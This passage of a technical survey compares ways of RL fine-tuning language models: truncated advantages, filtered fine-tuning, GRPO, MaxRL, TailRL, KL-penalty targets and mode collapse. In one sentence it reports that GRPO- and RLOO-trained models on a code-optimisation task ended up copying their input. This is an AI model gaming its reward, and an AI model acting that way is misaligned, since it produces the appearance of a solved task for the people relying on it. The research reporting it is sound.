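The two averages therefore point in exactly opposite directions. Pushing rejected outputs down moves the parameters the same way, on average, as pushing accepted outputs up. Since ∇m = m g₊, the two parts of the expected update are

accepted outputs: m(1 − m) g₊ = (1 − m) ∇m,

rejected outputs: −m(1 − m) g₋ = m ∇m.

The accepted and rejected parts add up to ∇m, and truncation keeps only the accepted part. In the five-answer example, each part is (0.025, 0.055, 0.045, −0.0625, −0.0625), half of the full update. On a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, rejected outputs make up 99% of the samples but contribute only 1% of the expected update. At a success rate of 90%, they contribute 90% of it.

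YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, turned the truncated advantage into a training method, WAPO. They derived a factor of 1 − m when the developer divides by the number of samples, and (1 − m)/m when the developer divides by the number of successes. They chose the first because the second grows rapidly when successes are rare, and a rare success may be a fluke.

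The factor 1 − m matters once there are several prompts, because it shrinks the updates for easy ones. Since pass@2 is 1 − (1 − m)², the truncated update (1 − m)∇m is the gradient of half of pass@2. Dropping the negative advantages thus changes the objective from success in one attempt to at least one success in two.

### Small batches

These results concern averages over unlimited samples, while a real update uses a handful. Suppose a batch from the five-answer base model contains answer 2 twice, answer 4 once and answer 5 once. The baseline is 0.5, and the two updates to the scores are

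| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advantages | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Truncated advantages | −0.025 | +0.195 | −0.045 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |

The scores of answers 1 and 3 don't change when all advantages are kept, but they fall when the advantages are truncated. Both answers are correct, and their scores fall only because the batch happened not to contain them. These decreases average out over many batches as long as the model changes little between batches. If the model changes quickly, the scores of the missing answers may not have time to recover, which would help explain why researchers have measured a faster loss of entropy under positive-only training.

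YSS and colleagues looked at single tokens and found a less obvious effect. If the model's next-token probabilities are p and it samples token s, a small step with advantage Adv and step size η changes the probability of any other token i by approximately

η · Adv · p_i ( C − p_s − p_i ), where C = Σ p_j².

If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, then C = 0.36. Rewarding the third token lowers the probabilities of the first two but raises that of the fourth, because 0.36 − 0.1 − 0.1 is positive. Rewarding an unlikely token can therefore make other unlikely tokens more probable, whether or not they are good.

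They tested which updates were harmful by training SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and masking out some of the tokens. The model learned quickly but later collapsed when trained on negative advantages alone. Training it on positive advantages alone worked about as well as DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping and length normalisation. In wider tests on mathematics and multi-step question answering, with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, WAPO matched or beat GRPO and two of its variants, with the clearest gains where the other methods collapsed.

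Dividing a sample's gradient by its length has opposite effects on answer length for correct and wrong samples. Among correct answers, it favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger update. YSS and colleagues saw one positive-only method drift towards terse answer templates and attributed the drift to this division. Among wrong answers, it penalises each token of a long answer less than each token of a short one. A developer who removes the negative samples to simplify training may therefore change the length of the answers unintentionally.

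### Stale samples and clipping

When an RL program takes several steps on one batch, the samples after the first step come from an older model, π_old. A program can correct for this by multiplying each sample's contribution by the importance ratio π(y)/π_old(y), since

E_old[ (π(y)/π_old(y)) v(y) ∇ log π(y) ] = E_π[ v(y) ∇ log π(y) ].

The expected update on accepted samples is still a policy gradient if it includes the ratio. Without the ratio, the update lowers the forward KL from the old model's filtered distribution, as ordinary RFT does. The ratio can become very large or very small, so implementations also clip it. For an accepted output, clipping removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has risen by more than a set proportion since sampling.

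In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much these corrections matter. They ran RAFT, an iterated form of RFT, on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping but still trains only on accepted answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

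| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Plain policy gradient, rewards +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |

GRPO beat RAFT by 4.0 points on the larger model and 2.5 on the smaller. Correcting for stale samples with importance ratios and clipping recovered 3.8 and 1.7 of those points without training on any rejected answers. Importance ratios without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so the gain required both. In these runs, most of RAFT's deficit came from how it handled old samples rather than from the lack of negative samples.

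The plain policy gradient used rejected answers and still did worse than RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues traced much of its poor performance to prompts on which all four answers were wrong. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, such a prompt lowers the probability of the sampled answers without indicating which answers should become more likely. GRPO's baseline makes every advantage zero in that case. Accepted-only training also learned faster than GRPO for the first one or two hundred iterations, but GRPO then overtook it.

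The equivalence holds even less well when the developer never refreshes the samples. In Chaudhry's single-round RFT, only the first update was a policy-gradient step in the sense of the identity. Repeated passes over a fixed pool can also lead a flexible model to memorise the pool's texts, and their likelihood is then a poor guide to success on new samples.

STaR meets the conditions only loosely. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that they took many steps on each batch and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so produces one fixed text per question instead of a random sample. They also restarted from the original model for each round of fine-tuning, so they applied the gradient to a different model from the one that had produced the samples. They called STaR an approximation to a policy gradient and left a closer study of the link to future work.

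### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of this kind in *RL in Name Only?*. RL theory was built for an agent that acts, sees what happens and acts again. They point out that in the usual set-up for language models, the "state" is only the text so far, and the reward arrives at the end, where GRPO shares it equally among all tokens. The model in effect makes one choice, a complete answer, and receives one reward. They then drop the KL penalty from GRPO's objective and assume that the importance ratios stay within the clipping range. This reduces the objective to a weighted sum that raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones.

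The paper calls this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning and concludes that the value of RL here comes from fresh sampling and selection by outcome. But the version it matches with GRPO also trains on incorrect answers, weighting them −1 and correct answers +1, which few people would call filtering. In expectation, these weights give 2∇m, the policy gradient at twice the step size. The close match with GRPO therefore shows that GRPO's weighting of samples matters little, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a developer can do without negative samples.

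Samineni and colleagues' positive-only runs are more directly relevant to that. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

| | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
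| Correct and incorrect answers | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| Correct answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Incorrect answers only | 55.3% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |

On GSM8K, training on correct answers alone scored 3 to 4 points below GRPO. The gaps were similar for two Llama models, at 4.7 and 2.6 points. On Countdown, it scored 6 points above GRPO with the smaller Qwen model and 18 points below with the larger one. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods were within a point of each other. Each test set has only about a thousand problems, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance, but an 18-point gap is unlikely to be.

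The most surprising result is in the last row, where a model trained only to avoid its own wrong answers did as well on GSM8K as one trained to imitate its right ones. This follows from the mirror-image argument, since the two updates are identical in expectation. The argument doesn't explain the zero on Countdown, which has to come from something the expectation leaves out. One possibility is that each rejected attempt removes just one of a huge number of wrong expressions, so the useful signal is too small relative to the noise. Samineni and colleagues suggest only that harder tasks may need positive examples.

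### Weighting the prompts

For a single prompt, multiplying the update by a constant is like changing the learning rate. Across many prompts, the constants differ, so they change how much each prompt contributes to what the model learns.

Pooling all the accepted samples weights each prompt by its success rate. If the samples are fresh and equally many for each prompt, the expected update is the sum of ∇m over prompts, which is the gradient of expected reward. If the developer instead gives every prompt the same total weight, by averaging over its accepted samples, the update for each prompt is

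∇m / m = ∇ log m,

the gradient of the log success probability.

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that both methods belong to a larger family. With a binary grader, several common algorithms perform gradient ascent on the average of some increasing function h(m) over the prompts. For plain policy gradient, h(m) = m. Averaging over accepted samples gives approximately h(m) = log m, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives approximately h(m) = 2 arcsin √m. The derivative of h is the weight on ∇m for each prompt.

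| Success rate m | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward: 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated advantage: 1 − m | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GRPO: 1/√(m(1 − m)) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Log success: 1/m | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Expected reward has a weight of 1 in every column, but it doesn't treat all prompts equally, because ∇m is itself tiny for hard prompts. If a prompt has one correct answer with its own adjustable score, the gradient of m with respect to that score is m(1 − m). That is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred tries, so the gradient of expected reward is about 25 times larger for the easier prompt. The gradient of log success is instead larger for the harder prompt, at 0.99 compared with 0.5.

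*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) argues that this effect weakens STaR because difficult questions contribute little to the gradient, so the model may not learn to solve those it cannot yet solve. The shortage of texts for hard prompts in Chaudhry's pooled data has the same cause.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over plain m. For a single question, maximising any increasing h is equivalent to maximising m, and a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly maximises all of them at once. They compare the dispute over GRPO and its rivals to arguing about which of two standard loss functions is better for classification. They acknowledge that h may affect how training proceeds, and that its effect with many questions is hard to guess.

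### Maximum Likelihood RL

Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that a model that reasons before it answers should be trained to maximise the log-probability of the right answer rather than the probability itself, just as an image classifier is trained to maximise the log-probability of the right label. They think people use expected reward instead only because no one can differentiate through the sampled reasoning.

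They expand the logarithm in powers of the failure probability:

log m = −(1 − m) − (1 − m)²/2 − (1 − m)³/3 − …

Each power (1 − m)^k equals 1 − pass@k, and so

∇ log m = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary RL keeps only the first term of the series, while MaxRL keeps more terms as the developer draws more samples. For each prompt, MaxRL draws N outputs and averages ∇ log π over the K that succeed, or skips the prompt if K is zero. The expected value of this estimate is exactly the first N terms of the series. Extra samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log m, whereas with plain policy gradient they reduce the noise in a fixed objective. At a success rate of 1%, the prompt's weight is about 15 with 16 samples, and its limit is 100 as N grows.

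So far this is RFT on fresh samples with equal weight per prompt. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the average reward to reduce noise, so the rejected samples also contribute to the gradient. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +7 and each wrong one has −1, compared with about +2.6 and −0.4 under GRPO.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested the idea on image classification, where they could compute the true log-likelihood gradient. Given enough samples, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training, while plain policy gradient made little progress from its low starting accuracy. They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes, comparing MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a policy gradient whose baseline for each sample is the average reward of the others. At every k for which they measured pass@k, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128,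 and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

The GSM8K experiment used a 360-million-parameter model, trained for up to 50 passes over the same problems. GRPO and RLOO peaked in pass@1 after about 10 passes, and their pass@k fell heavily. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them at around 30 passes and kept pass@k above the starting model's for much of the run. The largest experiment used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks and improved pass@k over the base model in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same coverage.

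All methods in these comparisons trained on-policy, and for any single prompt their expected updates point in nearly the same direction. The differences in their results therefore come mainly from how each method weights the prompts. This counts against Davis and Recht's indifference between scalings. It also counts against the idea that filtering is just RL with less information, since a filter that treats prompts equally already has the weighting that did best here. However, the evidence comes from the method's inventors, and their largest language model had 4 billion parameters.

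### Graded rewards

The mirror-image argument fails when the score is graded. Suppose three equally likely answers have scores of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average is 0.53, so the middle answer has a small positive advantage, and the full expected policy gradient changes the three logits by (+0.156, +0.022, −0.178). Setting the negative advantage to zero gives (+0.096, −0.037, −0.059). The middle answer's logit now falls even though the answer is better than average, so truncation has changed the direction of the update as well as its size.

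A threshold restores the identity but changes the objective. RFT that keeps every fresh output scoring at least 0.5 follows the policy gradient for the probability of scoring at least 0.5, so it gives the answers scoring 0.6 and 1 equal weight.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to MaxRL from an overlapping group, use every threshold at once. For scores between 0 and 1, their method, TailRL, maximises

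∫₀¹ log P( r(y) > τ ) dτ,

the log-probability of beating a threshold τ, averaged over all thresholds. A high threshold that the model rarely beats gets a large weight, just as a hard prompt does in MaxRL. The gradient is again a series with weights 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, but the expected best score among k samples replaces pass@k. For a binary grader the method reduces to MaxRL.

To estimate the gradient from a group of samples, the training program divides one unit of weight equally among the samples that score above each threshold, then adds up each sample's weight across thresholds. Suppose three samples score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three split the weight for thresholds up to 0.2, so each gets 0.067. The top two split the next 0.3, and the best sample gets all of the last 0.4. The totals are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617, so the best sample gets about nine times the weight of the worst, compared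 with 4.5 times if weights were proportional to scores. As with MaxRL, the program then subtracts the group's average weight to reduce noise.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that a model trained with TailRL learned to navigate mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods based on expected reward failed. On a task that involved locating items on a computer screen, TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with at least 128 times fewer samples. On a code-optimisation task, the best of 1,024 samples from the TailRL model ran 7.7 times faster than the original program, while the models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying their input.

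## The view that the target matters more than the direction of KL

GX-Chen and colleagues start from the fact that both directions of KL reach zero only when the model equals the target. If a model is flexible enough to match its target, either direction leads to the same distribution, and a model that loses variety in training has learned a narrow target. They argue that the usual RL objective defines such a target, and that developers who want variety should change the target.

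In their two-peaked example, a model with a separate adjustable probability for each value closely matched the target within 400 steps under either direction of KL. They consider large neural networks similarly flexible.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues concluded in an October 2025 preprint that variety depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty, the rewards and the base model's probabilities, and not on the type of KL. In the 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they say more carefully that the choice of penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises, so its effect is not simply mode-seeking or mode-covering. They still hold that, with either direction of KL, common settings put most of the target's probability in a single high-reward region.

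### The ratio between two outputs

The reward-tilted distribution is p_β(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing its value for one output by its value for another cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log( p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) ) = log( a(y₁) / a(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

Anyone who knows the base model's probabilities and the rewards can calculate how much more likely one output is than another under the target distribution, without training a model.

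Suppose the base model gives two outputs the same probability, and the grader scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, the target makes the higher-scoring output 2.7 times as probable as the other. At β = 0.02, the factor is 148. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43. A learned reward model rarely gives two good essays exactly the same score, so at a small β the target makes one far more probable than the other even when the difference in score is meaningless. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because the optimum still depends exponentially on the reward.

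*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", in the sense that the optimum gives every output a probability above zero. The proof is compatible with the calculation above, but this guarantee matters little in practice, because an output 10^43 times less probable than its rival will never be sampled.

If two outputs have equal rewards, the second term of the formula vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the base model, at every β. In the five-answer example, answer 2 remains 2.2 times as probable as answer 1 however weak the penalty. The same holds for the total probabilities of two groups of equally rewarded outputs, such as all the proofs by induction and all the proofs by contradiction. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with 100 possible outputs, where one of two equally good answers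 was 15 times as probable as the other both before and after training. *SAGE* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why RL neglects correct solutions that the base model rarely produces.

Whether this counts as a loss of variety depends on the definition. Kruszewski and colleagues value the filtered model because it keeps the base model's ratios among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. By that definition, the same filtered model lacks variety whenever the base model gives one correct answer a much higher probability than the others. Small differences per token can easily produce such gaps in long texts. If each token of one 200-token proof is 10% less probable than the matching token of another, the two proofs differ in probability by a factor of more than a billion. Changing the direction of KL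 can't remove this gap, since both directions lead a flexible model to the same target.

When outputs differ in both reward and base-model probability, β decides which one the target prefers. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives the value at which they are equally probable:

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log a(y₁) − log a(y₂) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with two outputs that had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base-model log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The formula gives a β of 0.13. In their runs, the trained model gave higher probability to the more common output at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward one at β = 0.10.

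### Penalising forward KL and fitting by forward KL

Researchers who favour forward KL want to minimise the forward KL from a target to the model. Some developers have tried to get the same benefit by keeping the RL objective and swapping the arguments of its penalty:

J_fwd(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(a || π).

The two procedures are easy to confuse, but their gradients differ. Fitting the filtered model by forward KL means imitating accepted base-model outputs. The gradient of J_fwd is

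∇J_fwd = E_π[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ] + β E_a[ ∇ log π(y) ],

which is an ordinary policy gradient plus imitation of all base-model outputs, right and wrong alike. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for rewards in general, this is not the gradient of the forward KL from any fixed target. They therefore warn against expecting mode-covering behaviour from it.

The optimum is also a different distribution. Its probabilities are

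β a(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes them sum to one. In the five-answer example with β = 0.1, this optimum is wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% under the usual penalty. It is also much less sensitive to small differences in reward. If there are only two outputs, equally probable under the base model and with rewards 0.1 apart, it prefers the better one by about 200 to 1 at β = 0.001, compared with exp(100) to 1. So the direction of the penalty does affect how concentrated the target is. But 200 to 1 is still close to a single answer, and outputs with equal rewards again keep their base-model ratio.

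GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may penalise forward KL by accident because of how it estimates the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes the narrowing of RL-trained models to the "mode-seeking nature" of the reverse-KL penalty and cites GX-Chen and colleagues for this, although their paper disputes that general intuition. *ARMOR* also reports that the forward KL from the base model rose far above the reverse KL as performance fell, and interprets this as a sign that the model had dropped useful ways of reasoning. However, removing wrong answers also raises the forward KL, which is infinite for the filtered model even though that model has lost only errors.

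Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that the choice of divergence is crucial to preserving diversity in RL with checkable answers, and that it has been neglected. This need not conflict with the view that the target matters more than the direction of KL when the divergence is used to penalize departure from the base model, because changing the penalty also changes the target.

### Levelling the rewards

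The formula for equal probabilities also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues call theirs Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold τ for a good output. In each batch, the training program picks an anchor z, the good output with the highest base-model probability. It leaves rewards below τ alone and replaces the reward of every good output with

r̄(y) = r(z) + β ( log a(z) − log a(y) ).

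The rarer a good output is under the base model, the larger its bonus. Substituting the new reward into the tilted distribution gives a(y) exp(r̄(y)/β) = a(z) exp(r(z)/β). The right side is the same for every good output y, so the target gives them all equal probability. In the five-answer example with β = 0.1, answer 2 is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. Answer 3 gets 1.020 and answer 1 gets 1.079, and the target now gives each of the three answers a probability of about one third.

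The bonus is proportional to β, so the method has no effect in runs without a KL penalty. The method also weakens the base model's influence. When the bonus and the penalty are combined, a good output's base-model probability cancels out, and training in effect rewards good outputs that the current model seldom produces. If the grader wrongly passes some strange text, that text is no longer penalized for being rare under the base model.

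GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a task with two right answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary RL runs ended up giving only one of the two answers. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often and earned similar rewards.

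Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but apparently not all. This is a problem for the target view. With equal rewards, the tilted target keeps the base model's ratio between 1 and 2, so a run that ends on 2 alone does not match the target, and something else must have narrowed it.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended user requests, with a learned reward model as the grader. The test used new prompts and a different reward model.

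| | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.0 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 4.0 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.9 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.1 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.6 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of answer. Only the forward-penalty version of MARA stands out from ordinary RL on these two measures, by roughly two standard errors. Semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, fell in every trained model, and MARA did not restore it.

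The third test was in drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and simulations score them. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established RL method, increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules by about 4% at a moderate score threshold and 11 to 13% at a stricter one, in two tasks with five runs each. These gains are modest. The variety of molecular structures stayed roughly the same, so a levelled target evidently doesn't guarantee every kind of variety.

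*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective, and says the KL penalty only opposes a pressure that expected reward creates. Its remedy divides each reward by the model's current probability of the outcome. If the training program treats this quotient as a constant, the average update becomes Σ r(y) ∇ log π(y). This is maximum likelihood on a target whose probabilities are proportional to the rewards, so the method both changes the target and fits it by forward KL.

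### Pass@k with a KL penalty

Training for pass@k looks like another way to obtain a more varied target. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what a flexible model would learn from a pass@k objective with the usual KL penalty. For a binary grader, the optimum is again the base model with an exponential tilt, but with an effective β that differs from prompt to prompt:

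β_eff = β / ( k (1 − m\*)^(k−1) ),

where m\* is the success rate of the optimum. The denominator is the derivative of pass@k, 1 − (1 − m)^k, at m\*. It measures how much a small rise in the success rate still adds to the chance of at least one success in k attempts. On an easy prompt this is almost nothing, so the penalty dominates and the model stays near the base model.

To find m\*, one solves

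k (1 − m\*)^(k−1) = β log( m\* (1 − A) / ( A (1 − m\*) ) ),

where A is the base model's acceptance rate. The table gives the solutions for β = 0.5.

| Base model's success rate | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the optimum, k = 1 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| Success rate at the optimum, k = 8 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Effective β, k = 8 | 0.31 | 11 | 625,000 |

With k = 8, the success rate on the hard prompt rises more than three times as much as with k = 1, while the rate on the easy prompt barely changes. Within each prompt, the log-ratio formula still applies with β_eff in place of β, so correct answers keep their base-model ratios. Pass@k training therefore preserves variety by barely changing the model's answers to easy prompts, rather than by evening out the probabilities of different correct answers to the same prompt.

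For graded rewards, Matrenok and colleagues derived the optimum for the expected best score among k samples. It is a tilt by a transformed reward, which again depends only on an output's score, so outputs with equal scores keep their probability ratio.

They used these results to convert ordinary RL methods into pass@k methods. The developer estimates each prompt's acceptance rate once from base-model samples, solves for m\*, and rescales that prompt's reward or penalty. On math and programming tasks, this approach performed as well as a dedicated pass@k algorithm that needed many more sampled answers.

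### Models that cannot match the target

The target view assumes that the model can reach its target. Dymetman objects that language models often cannot, and that a small β then favours accurate but narrow fits. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that the direction of KL matters for restricted models, so the disagreement is over whether large language models are restricted in this way. In GX-Chen and colleagues' toy models, every output has its own parameter, whereas a language model computes the probabilities of all texts, for all prompts, from one shared set of parameters.

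*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) raises the same doubt about FlowRL, which builds an explicit target from the rewards and so seems to follow the advice to design the target first. Sampling from that target is impractical, so FlowRL fits it using reverse KL, and the paper describes the method as still prone to mode-seeking.

Both explanations could be true of the same run. The objective may define a narrow target, and a misspecified model may then lose some of the little variety that target has.

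### Runs that stop before the optimum

Real training also stops long before it reaches any optimum, so the route matters even for a flexible model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared the routes for a model with one adjustable score per output. For a target p and a current model π, one gradient step of size η changes the score of output y by

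forward KL: η ( p(y) − π(y) ),

reverse KL: η π(y) [ log( p(y)/π(y) ) + KL(π || p) ].

In the reverse-KL step, the current probability π(y) multiplies everything, so an output that the model has almost stopped producing hardly moves.

At the start of training with a binary grader, this makes no difference. The tilted target multiplies the base model's probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another, so the two steps point in the same direction. The directions differ once the ratios between the model's probabilities of correct answers have drifted from the base model's, for example through sampling noise. Suppose that in the five-answer example the target is the tilted distribution with β = 0.2, and the model's probability of answer 1 has fallen to 0.001.

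| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.199 | 0.437 | 0.358 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Current model | 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.397 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Forward-KL step, η = 1 | +0.198 | −0.163 | −0.039 | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| Reverse-KL step, η = 1 | +0.006 | −0.056 | +0.047 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The forward-KL step raises the score of answer 1 about 36 times as much as the reverse-KL step does. The reverse-KL step mostly raises answer 3, although the model already gives that answer a higher probability than the target does. Both methods reach the target if training continues long enough, but a reverse-KL run that stops early will have recovered little of answer 1's probability.

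Tajwar and colleagues prove several general results of this kind under stated conditions. If two outputs have the same target probability, and it is well above the model's current probability for either, reverse KL favours the one the model already produces more often. If two outputs are equally probable now but have different target probabilities, reverse KL separates their probabilities faster than forward KL.

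They regard this speed as an advantage. In synthetic tasks that rewarded answers of a certain length, a method that also made worse answers less likely clearly beat supervised training when the base model rarely produced the rewarded lengths, but the two performed about equally well when those lengths were common. A developer who wants quick improvement far from the base model may therefore accept some narrowing.

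They also divide RFT, classifying supervised training on a fixed pool as forward KL and reward-weighted training on fresh samples as reverse KL, along with RL. On this view, iterated RFT loses some of the protection that a single round has.

Kruszewski and colleagues give a related reason for expecting RL to narrow a model's outputs even when its target is diverse. The reward term in the reverse-KL gradient grows as 1/β, while the term that preserves the base model's probability ratios does not. At β = 0.01, an output that has fallen to a hundredth of its base-model probability gains only 0.046 from the KL term, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct. Noise in the rewards can easily hide a correction this small.

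GX-Chen and colleagues derived their theory for the optimum, but they ran their experiments partly to see whether a better target still helps when training stops before reaching it. The integer task suggests that it does, because MARA kept both answers in many runs where ordinary RL had lost one.

### Separating the path from the optimum

Kruszewski and colleagues propose comparing a run in which α rises gradually, from near forward KL to near reverse KL, with a run that keeps α at the same high value throughout. The gradual run would have to stay at that final value for long enough, because otherwise it might keep more variety only because it spent less time near reverse KL. Adding a run in which α falls from high to low would show whether a model can regain coverage it lost early.

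Kruszewski and colleagues left the experiment to future work, and nobody appears to have published results from it. The closest result is from Dymetman's three-token model, where starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse even without misspecification. This suggests that the optimization path contributes to the collapse, at least in a model with 27 possible outputs.

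## What repeated rounds of filtering do

In RFT, the target is fixed within a round but changes with the model from one round to the next. The forward-KL view assumes a fixed target and predicts that the model's outputs stay varied, while the policy-gradient view predicts that repeated filtering makes them less varied, as RL does. Which prediction holds depends on the grader, the number of samples, and how closely the model fits each round's data before the next round begins.

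### Exact rounds

Suppose the developer has unlimited samples, a binary grader, and a model that reproduces its training distribution exactly. The first round produces the filtered model. Every output of that model passes the grader, so later rounds discard nothing and leave the model unchanged. In the five-answer example, it stays at (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

When the same output can pass one time and fail another, each round of filtering shifts the model further toward outputs that pass more often. Suppose a coding agent's tests are unreliable, so that one patch passes 90% of the time and another 30%, and the agent initially writes both equally often. Each round weights each patch by its pass rate, so the better patch's share rises to 75% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three.

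Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that an exact round never lowers the success rate. For a single choice, the relative gain equals the variance of the success rate across the options divided by the square of its mean. The gain is therefore tiny when the options succeed about equally often. In Russo's example, two equally likely options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The better option needs about 230 such rounds to reach a probability of 99%.

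If each round weights an output by w(y), then after k rounds its probability is

p_k(y) = a(y) w(y)^k / Z_k,

where Z_k makes the probabilities sum to one. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, derive this formula for a single choice and prove that the process converges to the best options that the starting model can produce. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) contains an earlier theorem about the same kind of update. The speed depends on the ratio between the top scores. Suppose one output scores 1.0 and starts at a probability of 0.1, while the only alternative scores 0.9. The two become equally likely after about 21 rounds, and the better one reaches 90% after 42. If the alternative scored 0.99, reaching 90% would take more than 400 rounds.

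If each round uses the exponential weights exp(r(y)/β), k rounds give the reward-tilted distribution for β/k. Fifty rounds at a mild β of 1 therefore give β = 0.02, which tilts the distribution strongly even when scores differ only slightly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that developers retrain on the pictures users pick. It shows that when users choose from a large enough set, t rounds of retraining are equivalent to KL-regularised RL with β = 1/t.

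They also prove that the process converges to the base model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) reaches the same limit when it leaves out differences between users' preferences. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model, so the limit can be a single output, and that output's top score may be an error.

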